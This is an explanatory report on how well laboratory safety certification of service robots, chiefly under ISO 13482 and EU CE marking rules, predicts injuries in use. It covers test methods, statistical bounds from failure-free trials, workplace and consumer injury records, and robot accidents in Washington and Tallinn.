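# What laboratory certification of robots predicts about their behaviour in the field

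## What a robot safety certificate claims and how its predictions can be tested

A service robot is a robot that does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, either at home, like a robot vacuum cleaner, or in commercial settings such as shops and care homes. Before selling a service robot, its maker usually has to show that it meets safety requirements. Much of the evidence comes from a laboratory, where technicians drive the robot at a dummy, block its wheels or measure how hard it pinches. After the sale, patchy evidence from use accumulates in injury reports, complaints and recalls.

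The predictive validity of a robot test is how closely its results agree with what later happens in use, such as whether robots that do well in the laboratory go on to hurt few people. The term comes from psychology, where researchers apply it to aptitude tests. A robot test can have little predictive validity even if it is careful, repeatable and expensive.

### What moves the robot

Programmers write the rules that control a simple robot vacuum cleaner. For example, when the bumper switch closes, the robot stops, reverses and turns. An engineer can read those rules and predict what the robot will do when it hits a chair leg.

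A learned controller, which research papers call a policy, is software that turns sensor readings into robot movements and has been trained on data. For example, a kitchen arm might learn to load a dishwasher from a few thousand recordings of people steering it through the job. The arm has no hand-written rule for wine glasses, but it can handle them if the recordings included enough glasses like the ones in that kitchen. An engineer cannot determine whether they did by reading the software.

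Some learned controllers, called vision-language-action models, are built from a large pretrained model. They take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction, and output movements. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Embodied AI* as a form of next-token prediction, in which the model picks the robot's next movement much as a chatbot picks the next piece of a word. They report that robots with this general sort of AI have already unpacked groceries with little prior context.

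An embodied foundation-model agent is a robot whose choice of actions, and often its movements, come from a large pretrained model. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a particular place. The agent has to work out the steps and judge when it has finished, since successful washing motions do not prove that the cup is clean. The example also shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a failure. A tester who counts how often the gripper closes without the cup would record the same failure whether the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp was wrong for that cup, or the movement came too late.

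In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "embodied AI" only for machines that continuously couple learned perception, planning, action and feedback, which excludes preprogrammed and remotely operated robots. They describe the older tradition of robot safety as aiming to prevent harm from random hardware failures and software faults. A learned controller can cause harm even when the hardware works and the code has no bugs.

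### From the standard to the CE mark

In a conformity assessment, a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets stated requirements. The assessment does not establish whether those requirements are the right ones. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) gives a general definition that also covers services and people.

Laws tend to state safety requirements in general terms. A technical standard turns them into quantities that a laboratory can measure, such as force, distance and stopping time, and gives a method for measuring each. ISO 13482:2014 is the main international standard for personal care robots, which are non-medical service robots that help people directly and may touch or carry them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery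 Regulation, authorities presume that a machine that conforms to a harmonised standard is safe in the respects the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the EU's request, and the presumption takes effect once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The presumption does not extend to hazards that the standard's committee did not think of.

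Either the maker or an outside body checks the machine, depending on the product. The regulation lists categories of machines with a serious potential for harm. For categories in Part A, an outside body must take part in the assessment. For those in Part B, the maker may do the assessment alone if it built the machine to harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. A maker whose machine is not on the list assesses its own product, draws up the technical documentation and declares conformity on its sole responsibility. The European Commission says that the maker's own statement may be enough for products of low risk and complexity, and that the maker then carries out all the checks an outside body would have done.

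The outside body is a "notified body", an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised for the work. One of its procedures, EU type-examination, includes a type test, in which one or a few specimens are tested and the assessor takes the result to hold for every unit of the model. The body reads the technical documentation, examines a specimen that represents the planned production, runs tests or has a laboratory run them, and issues a certificate valid for at most five years. If the robot, the standards and the state of the art have not changed by then, the body renews the certificate without repeating the tests. It may release its evaluation report only with the maker's agreement, so an outsider may have no test results to compare with later injuries.

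The European Union's official guidance for businesses, *CE marking*, describes the CE mark as the manufacturer's statement that a product met EU requirements when it went on the market. No central EU body grants the mark. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number should appear beside the mark; without a number, the buyer is generally relying on the manufacturer's own claim. Danish Standards' *What is to be CE marked* adds that the rules require no testing for some products. The mark also doesn't show which law the manufacturer followed. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, so two robots in the same home may carry the same mark under different laws.

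The Netherlands Court of Audit warned in *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) that consumers cannot assume a product with a CE mark is safe. It reported that an average of 800 products a year had to be taken off the European market because they were unsafe or unhealthy. This shows that the mark does not guarantee safety, but not how often it misleads, because nobody has compared the 800 with the number of CE-marked products on sale.

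### Three things a test could predict

A robot safety certificate states that a specimen met specified requirements under specified conditions. A parent who buys the robot infers that it will injure few people at home, which depends on a prediction from the test. Test results might be used to predict which of two products is safer, how often a product will fail, or how it will fail, such as by running into a toddler or dropping a kettle.

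A test can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. In an invented example, a laboratory sends two fetch-and-carry robots, Model A and Model B, 1,000 times each towards an upright adult-sized dummy in a bare corridor. Model A fails to stop twice and Model B ten times. In their first year on sale, robots of each model come near a person a million times. At the laboratory failure rates, Model A would have about 2,000 accidents and Model B about 10,000. Suppose the real numbers are 9,000 and 15,000, and most of the victims tripped over a robot standing still in a dark hallway.

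A buyer who used the test to choose Model A chose well, but an insurer who used it to set Model A's premium was wrong by a factor of more than four. An engineer who used it to decide what to fix improved the brakes, although most of the accidents involved a stationary robot.

The reverse can also happen. A laboratory that stages only the most hazardous situations it can think of, with wet floors, crawling babies and dying batteries, may well find the failures that later occur in homes. But the failure rate it measures will be far higher than the rate in homes, because most hours in most homes are uneventful.

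Each prediction also needs its own kind of evidence. To check a ranking, a researcher needs several products with both a graded test score and a record in use, and a measure of how well the two orders agree, such as a correlation. A pass/fail result can't be used for this, because every certified robot has the same result and the robots that failed never went on sale, so they have no record in use. To check a prediction about the kind of failure, a researcher needs detailed descriptions more than a large number of cases. A dozen detailed accident reports could have revealed the problem with the dark hallway.

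To check a failure rate, a researcher must divide the number of incidents by exposure, measured in hours, encounters or units in use. A robot with 40 injuries across 400,000 homes has a rate of one per 10,000 homes, which is lower than the one per 2,000 for a robot with 10 injuries across 20,000 homes. The choice of unit can also change the result. A floor-cleaning robot that works in an empty supermarket at night runs for many hours but encounters few people, so it may look very safe per hour and very dangerous per encounter.

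Medicine has faced this problem for longer than robotics has. A drug-safety paper, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, notes that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to work out how common a side effect is. Incident counts for robots are often no better than those reports. The European Union's 2008 decision requires makers to test samples of products already on the market, investigate complaints and, if necessary, keep a register of them, but only "when deemed appropriate" given the risks.

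### What a clean test leaves open

A robot that passes every trial in a test may still have a failure rate above zero, but the result puts an upper bound on that rate. If the robot fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance equals 5%, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At any higher failure rate, a run with no failures would have less than a 5% chance of happening. For large *n*, the bound is very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

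*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It credits the rule to Hanley and recommends it for *n* above 30. Gao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to robots. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50.

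A tester can also start with a failure limit and calculate how many trials are needed to certify it. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating learned controllers, gives figures for a simulated walking task. Certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes about 45 episodes if none fails, or 77 if one fails. Certifying the same limit with 95% confidence takes 59 episodes without a failure.

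The rule works for hours as well as for trials. A 1,000-hour test with no failures is compatible with up to 3/1,000, or 0.003, failures an hour. If the maker sells 10,000 of these robots and their owners run them two hours a day, the fleet would run for 10,000 × 2 × 365 = 7.3 million hours a year. At 0.003 failures an hour, it would have about 21,900 failures a year.

This is a ceiling and should not be mistaken for a forecast. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes a similar complaint about the rule's use for drugs, where it can give a side effect that nobody has observed a higher frequency than the real one. The true number of robot failures might be nil. The trouble is that a clean test barely separates a robot that will never fail from one that will fail hundreds of times a year across the fleet:

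| True failures per hour | Chance of a clean 1,000-hour test | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 5% | 21,900 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 7,300 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 730 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 73 |

A laboratory relying only on failure-free test hours would need 2.19 million of them, equivalent to one robot running day and night for 250 years, to show that the fleet will have no more than ten failures a year. How much this matters depends on what counts as a failure. An upper bound of 21,900 failures may be acceptable if each one is a dropped sock, but it is too high if each one is a dropped pan of hot oil.

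A type test examines a single specimen, so when the same formula is used to estimate what share of the units have a manufacturing defect, *n* is 1. If that one robot is good, the upper bound on the share is still 95%. People are right to believe the true share is lower, but their confidence comes from the units being built to the same drawings and the maker controlling production, and very little of it from having tested one robot.

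### Whether test hours resemble hours of use

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that an hour in the laboratory is representative of an hour in use. Gao and colleagues caution that robot trials may be correlated. Fifty grasps of one cup, on one table and under one lamp, provide much less evidence about how a robot will perform in use than fifty grasps in fifty kitchens.

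It is tolerable to assume that a bumper switch will work in the field as it did in the laboratory. Its designer can list what affects it (speed, angle, temperature, dirt, wear), test it at the extremes and reasonably expect it to work in between. A learned controller responds to a whole camera image, and nobody has a list of everything in the image that affects it. Gao and colleagues point out that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes, and that a robot that recognises a new cup may still be unable to work out how to grip it. Perlo and colleagues see a lot of room for accidents wherever a robot's surroundings do not closely match its training data. They add that high autonomy and continuous learning challenge existing methods of safety testing. A robot that keeps learning after it is sold will differ from the one the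 laboratory tested.

An off-nominal condition is a situation that differs from those the controller was trained and normally tested in. Even if a robot spends few hours in such conditions, they can make an upper bound on its failures far too low. Suppose a household robot fails once in 100,000 ordinary hours, but 2% of its hours at home are off-nominal (a mirror leaning against a wall, a dog asleep on the rug), and in those it fails once in 20 hours. The fleet of 10,000 would then have about 7,370 failures a year, all but about 70 of them in off-nominal conditions. If the laboratory ran a very long test of 10,000 hours, all of them ordinary, the robot would have a 90% chance of finishing without a failure. The 3/*n* rule would then give an upper bound of 2,190 failures a year, less than a third of the true figure. Running the same test for longer would lower the bound and move it further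 from the true figure.

Defenders of certification reply, with good reason, that they never relied on sampling. The functional-safety tradition that Feng and colleagues describe works by analysing hazards and then assigning each safety function a required level of reliability. A safety function is a part of the control system, such as a protective stop, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. If a separate circuit cuts the motors whenever the arm presses too hard, it does not matter how the learned controller responded to the mirror, and a laboratory can test that circuit at its limits without reproducing any particular kitchen.

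I think the reply succeeds for the harms that a safety function can sense.

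## ISO 13482: what is tested before a personal care robot is sold

The list of harms that makers of personal care robots have to guard against comes mainly from ISO 13482. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in February 2014 as the first safety standard for service robots. The standard, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three types in particular. Mobile servant robots travel around, fetching objects or giving information. Physical assistant robots, such as exoskeletons, support their users' movements or add to their strength. Person carrier robots take people where they want to go.

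The standard excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, toys, flying and water-borne robots, industrial robots, medical devices, and robots for military or public-force use. It deals mainly with harm to people but also covers harm to pets and property where appropriate.

The maker's description of what a robot is for can decide which rules apply. ISO/TR 23482-2, a guide to applying ISO 13482, gives the example of an exoskeleton (ISO, 2019). If it helps a nurse lift a patient, it is a physical assistant robot under ISO 13482. If the patient wears it to compensate for a disability, it is a medical robot and other standards apply. A robot that serves drinks and also dispenses medication may have to meet both ISO 13482 and the standards for medical robots. If a robot could belong to more than one type, the maker chooses one and states the intended use and its limits.

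### From a list of hazards to a test

A maker following the standard goes through a list of hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces it, and verifies that the measures work. The hazards include battery charging, hot surfaces, sharp shapes, collisions, worn parts, navigation errors, wrong decisions by the robot, and people failing to notice it.

Suppose a company makes a waist-high robot that carries drinks around a house with a staircase. The robot could drive over the top step and land on somebody. The company estimates how bad the injury would be, how likely it is, and whether the person could get out of the way. It first tries to remove the hazard through design, perhaps by lowering the robot's top speed, then adds a safeguard, such as a downward-facing sensor that stops the wheels at an edge. It addresses the remaining risk in the manual, for example by instructing the owner to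 fit a stair gate. Finally, a tester drives the robot towards an edge and measures where it stops.

Most of the test methods are in a separate document, ISO/TR 23482-1, which ISO (2020) describes as guidelines. The maker uses its risk assessment to choose the tests and their settings, and may conclude that tests other than those in the document are acceptable. Two robots certified to ISO 13482 may therefore have passed different tests at different speeds. If the maker overlooks a hazard, the laboratory may never test for it.

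### Test conditions and stability

The robot arrives at the laboratory fully assembled and charged, and must pass its self-diagnostic checks. Unless the maker specifies otherwise, the room is between 10 and 30 °C, humidity is no higher than 80%, and the floor has a coefficient of friction between 0.75 and 1.0 (good grip). These are meant to be typical indoor conditions, but testers use the worst-case operating conditions where applicable. Slippery surfaces have a separate test. Dummies stand in for people where possible. A tester who has to ride or wear the robot can wear a safety harness attached to an overhead rail or wire.

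To check for electric shock, a tester uses artificial fingers to probe the parts a user can reach and measures the voltage. The tester does this once on a new robot and once on a robot that has already run for as many cycles as it would in a typical lifetime.

The tests of stability while travelling consist of 15 manoeuvres. Three are on flat ground, including braking on a split surface, which in vehicle testing means one with more grip under the wheels on one side. Six are on slopes, where the robot accelerates, brakes, turns fully around, drives across the incline and pivots on the spot. In the other six, it climbs or descends a step at various speeds, or crosses a gap. The tester looks for a loss of stability, and a robot that tips over fails. Other tests check the robot's stability when it stands still and when its arms or other parts move.

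Stability test results should carry over well from the laboratory to the home, because tipping depends on a few measurable quantities. If a stationary robot's centre of gravity is 0.5 m above the floor and midway between wheels 0.4 m apart, it will tip sideways on a slope steeper than about 22° (the tangent of that angle is 0.2/0.5). A heavy bag on top that raises the centre of gravity to 0.8 m lowers the limit to about 14°. The test can predict this failure if the maker anticipated such a load.

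### Collisions, obstacles and wear

The collision impact test checks whether the robot withstands a crash, and the laboratory may disconnect its obstacle sensor so that it cannot avoid one. Another test measures the likely injury to a person. A third measures how well the robot controls its force, both in contact that is part of its job, such as handing over a cup, and in contact that is not. For exoskeletons and other robots strapped to the body, the guidelines describe artificial tissue and surrogate skin that testers examine for damage.

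In the 2014 standard, ISO warned that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on impacts, such as limits for pain or injury. A laboratory could therefore measure the force of a collision precisely but have no agreed limit to compare it with. The 2020 guidelines include pass/fail criteria for collisions, and ISO has published numerical contact limits for industrial robots that work beside people.

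A tester puts an obstacle in the robot's path and measures how far from it the robot stops. A related test also records the robot's speed, since a robot may be designed to slow down near a person and stop only if it gets closer. Testers also drive the robot towards raised ground and drops to see whether it stops in time.

A laboratory stopping test predicts how well a robot will brake in the home better than it predicts how soon the robot will detect a person. For example, a robot might travel at 0.8 m/s, take 0.2 seconds to react, and then slow by 1 m/s every second. It would cover 0.16 m while reacting and 0.32 m while braking, or 0.48 m in all. If its sensor detects the laboratory's test piece from 1 m away, it stops with more than half a metre to spare. If the same sensor detects a crawling child in dark clothes only at 0.4 m, the robot hits the child at 0.4 m/s, half its original speed,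 even though its brakes work exactly as they did in the laboratory.

Because robots wear out, the laboratory also runs endurance tests. It exposes the robot to vibration combined with changes in temperature and humidity, checks its seals, and tests how it withstands pressure and long periods of driving. The laboratory also subjects the robot to electromagnetic disturbances like those phones and motors produce, and checks that its safety functions still work.

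The table of contents of ISO/TR 23482-1 shows how much space each group of tests takes up and whether it has its own section of pass/fail criteria:

| Tests | Approximate length | Own pass/fail section |
|---|---|---|
| Stability while travelling | 12 pages | Yes |
| Collision injury and contact force | 4 pages | Yes |
| Climate, vibration and wear | 4 pages | Yes |
| Stopping and slowing for obstacles and edges | 9 pages | No |
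| Localisation and navigation | 2 pages | No |
| Electromagnetic immunity | 1 page | No |
| Object identification | Under 1 page | No |

A test with no such section can still have a pass mark, because the maker's risk assessment or another standard may set one. But every group of tests that depends on the robot's sensors and software to interpret its surroundings lacks such a section.

In a round-robin test, several laboratories test the same product and compare their results. ISO acknowledged in 2020 that no formal round robins had taken place for these methods, because too few facilities in the world could carry them out. It added that nobody had yet used or evaluated the methods broadly, and advised users to apply them with care. If two laboratories would get different results from the same robot, at least one of those results is a poor guide to how the robot will behave in a home. I would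 want to see a round robin before reading much into a narrow pass.

### What the certificates have covered

The earliest certificates went to machines that make very few decisions and do not have to find their own way around a home. In 2013 the Japan Quality Assurance Organization certified Cyberdyne's HAL, a powered suit that helps people move their legs, against a draft of the standard. In 2014 it certified Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed, against the published version. Part of the bed detaches to become a reclining wheelchair, so a carer can move someone without lifting them. Its obvious hazards are trapping a hand or dropping the occupant, and a laboratory can reproduce both fairly realistically.

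Recent certificates cover more ambitious machines. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) reports that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, presented several Chinese robot companies with certificates for humanoids, consumer exoskeletons, household robots and outdoor mobile robots at a Berlin electronics show. The A3 Ultra, from the humanoid maker AGIBOT, received a certificate under EU radio equipment rules and others for electrical, mechanical and functional safety.

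Those labels describe kinds of safety but don't specify which tasks the robot can do safely. A functional-safety certificate may be good evidence that a protective stop works, but it does not show that the robot can safely carry a kettle past a toddler. To know what a certificate covers, a buyer would need to see which standard the laboratory used, which safety functions it assessed and what use the maker declared. Finding out whether certified robots have gone on to hurt people would require injury records.

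### The revision

ISO is replacing the 2014 standard with one for service robots in general. National standards bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed that draft as in the approval phase and the 2014 edition as current.

Some papers cite an "ISO 13482:2025", but no such edition exists, since the text was still a draft in mid-2026. The mistake may come from catalogues. *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, labels the draft "ISO/FDIS 13482:2025", where FDIS stands for "final draft international standard". *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar advertisement from the testing company Intertek, already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026", but that isn't evidence of publication either.

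ISO's 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers mobile, stationary and wearable robots for personal and professional use. It adds requirements on cybersecurity, data privacy and robots that use lifts, but is otherwise narrower than the 2014 edition. It drops person carriers and excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that come under other standards. Its scope is limited primarily to human safety and no longer mentions pets.

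The draft has a binding 17-page annex on functional safety, which covers how reliable each safety function must be. The maker works out the required reliability from the severity of the possible harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it. The maker can express the result as a performance level, a grade from *a* to *e* defined in another standard, ISO 13849. At level *d*, for example, a safety function should fail dangerously between once in a million and once in ten million hours on average.

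This is the closest that certification comes to predicting a failure rate. The fleet of 10,000 robots in the earlier example runs for 7.3 million hours a year, so at level *d* a given safety function would fail dangerously up to about seven times a year across the fleet. Such a failure would usually injure someone only if they were in the robot's way at that moment. Engineers can support a claimed failure rate without millions of hours of testing by calculating it from the failure rates of components, the use of duplicate circuits and the share of faults that the system detects by itself.

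However, the calculation doesn't count occasions when every component works but the scanner still misses something, such as a black dog on a dark rug. The draft refers to a 2019 technical specification for safety-related sensors that protect people, which was published after the 2014 edition. The draft also warns makers to consider whether existing figures on how fast people approach a machine suit the robot's intended users, especially children and elderly people. Somebody who trips and falls towards a robot may approach it much faster than the maker assumed.

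The draft treats collisions separately from contact that is part of the robot's work. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits, and a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk. Neither definition includes numbers, so the limits have to come from elsewhere. DIN lists an ISO project, begun in March 2026, on testing shock-absorbing robot covers that detect contact. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was still a working draft in April 2026, is meant to set common requirements for service and industrial robots.

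### Who tests the robot's decisions

Both versions of ISO 13482 cover harm from a robot's autonomous decisions. The only specific test that ISO/TR 23482-1 lists under that heading is object identification. Many safe decisions require recognising objects, but a robot may correctly identify a kettle, a table and a toddler and still put the kettle down where the toddler can reach it.

The test is also poorly suited to some learned controllers. In a conventional robot, one part of the software may identify a cup and another may decide what to do with it, so a tester can check the first part on its own. A vision-language-action model can move the robot without outputting what it has identified. A tester could prompt the model to name the objects on a table, but a correct answer would not show that the robot will move safely among them.

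ISO explained in 2019 why the standard's clause on autonomous decisions requires so little. It said that personal care robots still had little autonomy, often limited to simple decisions, so the maker remained fully responsible for what the robot did and had to judge which decisions it could safely leave to the machine. ISO expected robots to become more autonomous and thought later revisions would probably expand the clause. The clause takes up about a page in both the 2014 edition and the 2024 draft, although in the draft that includes a heading for verification and validation.

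That position was reasonable for a care bed, but it is much harder to defend for a humanoid that may take almost any spoken request. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology was advancing. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions.

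Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, raises a broader objection in *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026). He argues that safety depends on the relationship between robot and user, because each changes what the other does. He says the revision acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour but lacks binding criteria and test methods for hazards that arise from this relationship.

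A personal care robot could pass the test of its protective stop and still cause a fall. For example, it might approach an 85-year-old man from behind and stop half a metre away, as designed. He could turn round, be startled and fall without the robot touching him. A test with a dummy would not reveal this risk, because a dummy cannot be startled.

Lee's criticism doesn't apply to every part of the standard. ISO has published methods for measuring collisions, forces and stopping distances, and the draft calls for verifying the measures that make people aware of a robot. But I think he is right about the fall. Repeating it with frail volunteers would be dangerous, and no two people would react in the same way. Those are good reasons to use dummies, but using them leaves this kind of accident untested.

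Lee also asks whose behaviour the standard treats as normal. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, yet he says they are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard. A committee that included them would still need to turn their experience into a test. It might start by measuring how quickly a person using a walking frame can step aside, which a laboratory can do without letting anyone fall.

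## Injury and incident records for service robots

Robots may injure employees, owners, customers or passers-by, and different organisations record these injuries. Researchers have mostly studied the employee records, where most of the robots are factory machines rather than service robots.

### Injuries at work

US employers must report a work injury to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours if it leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, which led to 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and broken bones in the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mostly broken bones in the legs or feet. *Severe Work-Related Lower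 Extremity Injuries* counts 79,351 severe injury reports in those years, so about one in 1,000 involved a robot.

The reports are most useful for learning how robots hurt people. A laboratory that tests a mobile robot only by driving it at an upright dummy could miss that the robot detects a torso but not a foot. Sanders and colleagues call for collision avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs.

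The reports can't be used to calculate an injury rate. Employers do not have to report a shopper knocked over by a cleaning robot, or an employee's broken wrist that needs no hospital stay. OSHA's data also leave out most employers in states that run their own safety programmes. The reports have no field for the robot's model, its certificate or its hours of use, so researchers have to rely on a short written description for these details. Sanders and colleagues want those descriptions to be more detailed and structured.

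Compensation claims include milder injuries. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a state insurer that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" turned up 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read the description of each and kept 1,076. About 85% of these were medical-only claims, meaning the worker missed no more than seven days of work.

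Manufacturing accounted for 75.1% of the claims. The service sector had 158, but 98 of those came from temporary agency workers placed in factories. Only 64 claims in 20 years involved mobile robots.

A claim can be robot-related even if the robot did not malfunction. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, such as a back injury from lifting a robot part. In another case, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

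The insurer does not cover the self-employed, many contingent workers or most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Some injured workers never file a claim because they fear retaliation or do not understand the system. The claim descriptions are one to three sentences long, and in 55% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number in future.

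Robot-related claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped, but the evidence is weak. They could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers, and the claims do not show how many robots were in use. US work injuries of all kinds also became less common over those years. To show that the standards helped, a researcher would need to compare robots that met them with similar robots that did not.

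Mobile robots were involved in 30% of the severe accidents in the OSHA study but only 6% of the Ohio claims. The difference could mean that mobile robots cause worse injuries than stationary ones, but it could also arise because the OSHA reports are from later years on average, when mobile robots were probably more common, and because the two studies selected their cases differently.

Both studies had to find robot accidents in records that were not designed to identify them. Claims Journal (2019) quoted the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health as saying that the frequency of robot injuries was hard to establish because they had no standard classification codes. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes investigators in Washington state searching injury data for keywords, and says a standard classification would help them.

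### Consumer products and news reports

Other systems record injuries at home. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates product injuries from a sample of hospital emergency departments, whose records give the type of product but generally not the model. Companies must also tell the commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. If a recall follows, the notice usually gives the model, the number sold and the number of incidents the company knows of. Those figures allow a crude incident rate for the recalled product, but there is no rate to compare it with, because robots that haven't been recalled have no such notice.

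In the European Union, national authorities share alerts about dangerous products through a system called Safety Gate. An alert identifies the product and often the law or standard it failed to meet. But authorities can issue one after a laboratory test, before the product has hurt anyone, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of injuries.

Japan requires makers and importers to report serious accidents within ten days of learning about them. These include deaths, fires and injuries that take at least 30 days to treat, so a robot that caused many minor injuries might never appear in the records. None of these systems routinely records a product's hours of use or its voluntary safety certificates.

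The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI. Reporting to it is voluntary, and its coverage depends heavily on what journalists find interesting. Its *Incident 68*, about a security robot that drove into a fountain without hurting anyone, has 29 reports. Its page on the delivery robot company *Serve Robotics* shows one report for a robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026 after failing to detect the glass. The fountain entry has fields for the robot's level of autonomy and the nature of the failure, but none for certificates or hours of use.

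Some incidents become public only because the person affected recorded them. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes a collision in West Hollywood between a Serve robot and Mark Chaney's mobility scooter. Chaney filmed it, and the video had more than 26 million views within two weeks. Other incidents are reported years later. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a parking attendant who says a Starship Technologies robot knocked her down in autumn 2023. A researcher counting news reports in 2024 could easily have missed her case.

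GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* reports that about 100 delivery robots from two companies operate in Chicago, and that the city has created a category for complaints about them. The city could therefore estimate the number of complaints per robot, but to judge how dangerous the robots are, it would also need to know how far they travel and how many people they pass.

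### The robot in the fountain

On 17 July 2017, a Knightscope K5 security robot went down four steps into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington, DC. Engadget's *Drowned security robot wasn't a victim of foul play* (2017) reports that the robot was supposed to follow a set route away from hazards, and that staff had trained with it days earlier.

*The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself* (Keating, 2017) reports that Knightscope recovered data from the robot's "black box". The company told Inverse that the robot's software had failed to detect its wheels skidding on loose brick, which made its system for identifying drops unsuitable in that instance. One plausible explanation is that the robot estimated its position partly from the turning of its wheels, so the undetected skid left it closer to the steps than its software calculated.

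ISO 13482 probably did not cover the K5. A patrolling guard is not a servant, a wearable aid or a person carrier, and ISO published the standard's test guidelines only in 2020. Those guidelines include driving a robot towards a drop and a separate test for slippery surfaces. The K5 might have passed both, because each tests one hazard on its own, but at Washington Harbour it met a loose surface and a drop together. A laboratory could easily have reproduced that combination if somebody had thought to test it.

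It is unclear whether the K5 had any safety certificate. Even if it did, the accident would reveal little about how well certification predicts the failure rate, since a single fall is compatible with a very low or very high rate. Laboratories could, however, add a test for this kind of failure.

### The robot at the red light

The second accident took place in Tallinn, Estonia, at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were hurt.

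The robot belonged to Starship Technologies and was working for the delivery company Bolt. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

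The ISO 13482 tests would probably not have revealed this failure. The closest test is object identification, but a robot could recognise a traffic light in a well-lit laboratory and still misread one beside a bright advertisement at dusk. The collision tests measure the force on a person the robot hits, but this robot did not touch any of the injured passengers. A test that covered the accident would need a junction, other traffic and several lighting conditions, and its pass mark would have to account for harm to people some distance away.

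It is also unclear whether Starship's robot had a certificate under a service robot standard. A CE mark alone would not show whether anyone had tested how the robot reads traffic lights.

Daily Baltic mentions an earlier collision in Tallinn, in April 2020, when a delivery robot hit the wheel of a turning bus and nobody was hurt. Whether two known collisions with buses in six and a half years is a good record depends on how many roads the robots crossed in that time, a number Starship presumably has.

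The nine passengers also show how different records can each miss a robot's role in an injury. A system for work injuries would leave them out because they weren't at work. They didn't own the robot, so they would be unlikely to complain to a consumer agency about it. A police report might attribute their injuries to the bus braking, without mentioning the robot.

### What a study of certificates would need

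No published study appears to link certificates under service robot standards to injury or incident rates, and the existing records would not support one. A researcher would need to know the model and software version of every robot in an accident, since an update can change a robot's behaviour. The certificates would have to show which edition of the standard applied and which safety functions the laboratory assessed. To calculate rates, the researcher would also need exposure data, such as operating hours, for every model, including those with no accidents.

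The study would need to compare certified robots with uncertified ones that do similar work in similar places, since a certified robot in a nursing home may have more accidents than an uncertified one in an empty warehouse.

Even with all those fields, the study would have to be large. Suppose that certified robots injure one person per 20,000 robots a year and similar uncertified robots injure one per 10,000. If researchers followed 490,000 robots of each kind for a year, they would expect about 25 injuries in the certified group and 49 in the uncertified group. They would have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 robots in each group, they would expect 0.5 injuries in the certified group and one in the uncertified group, which is too few to usefully compare the rates.

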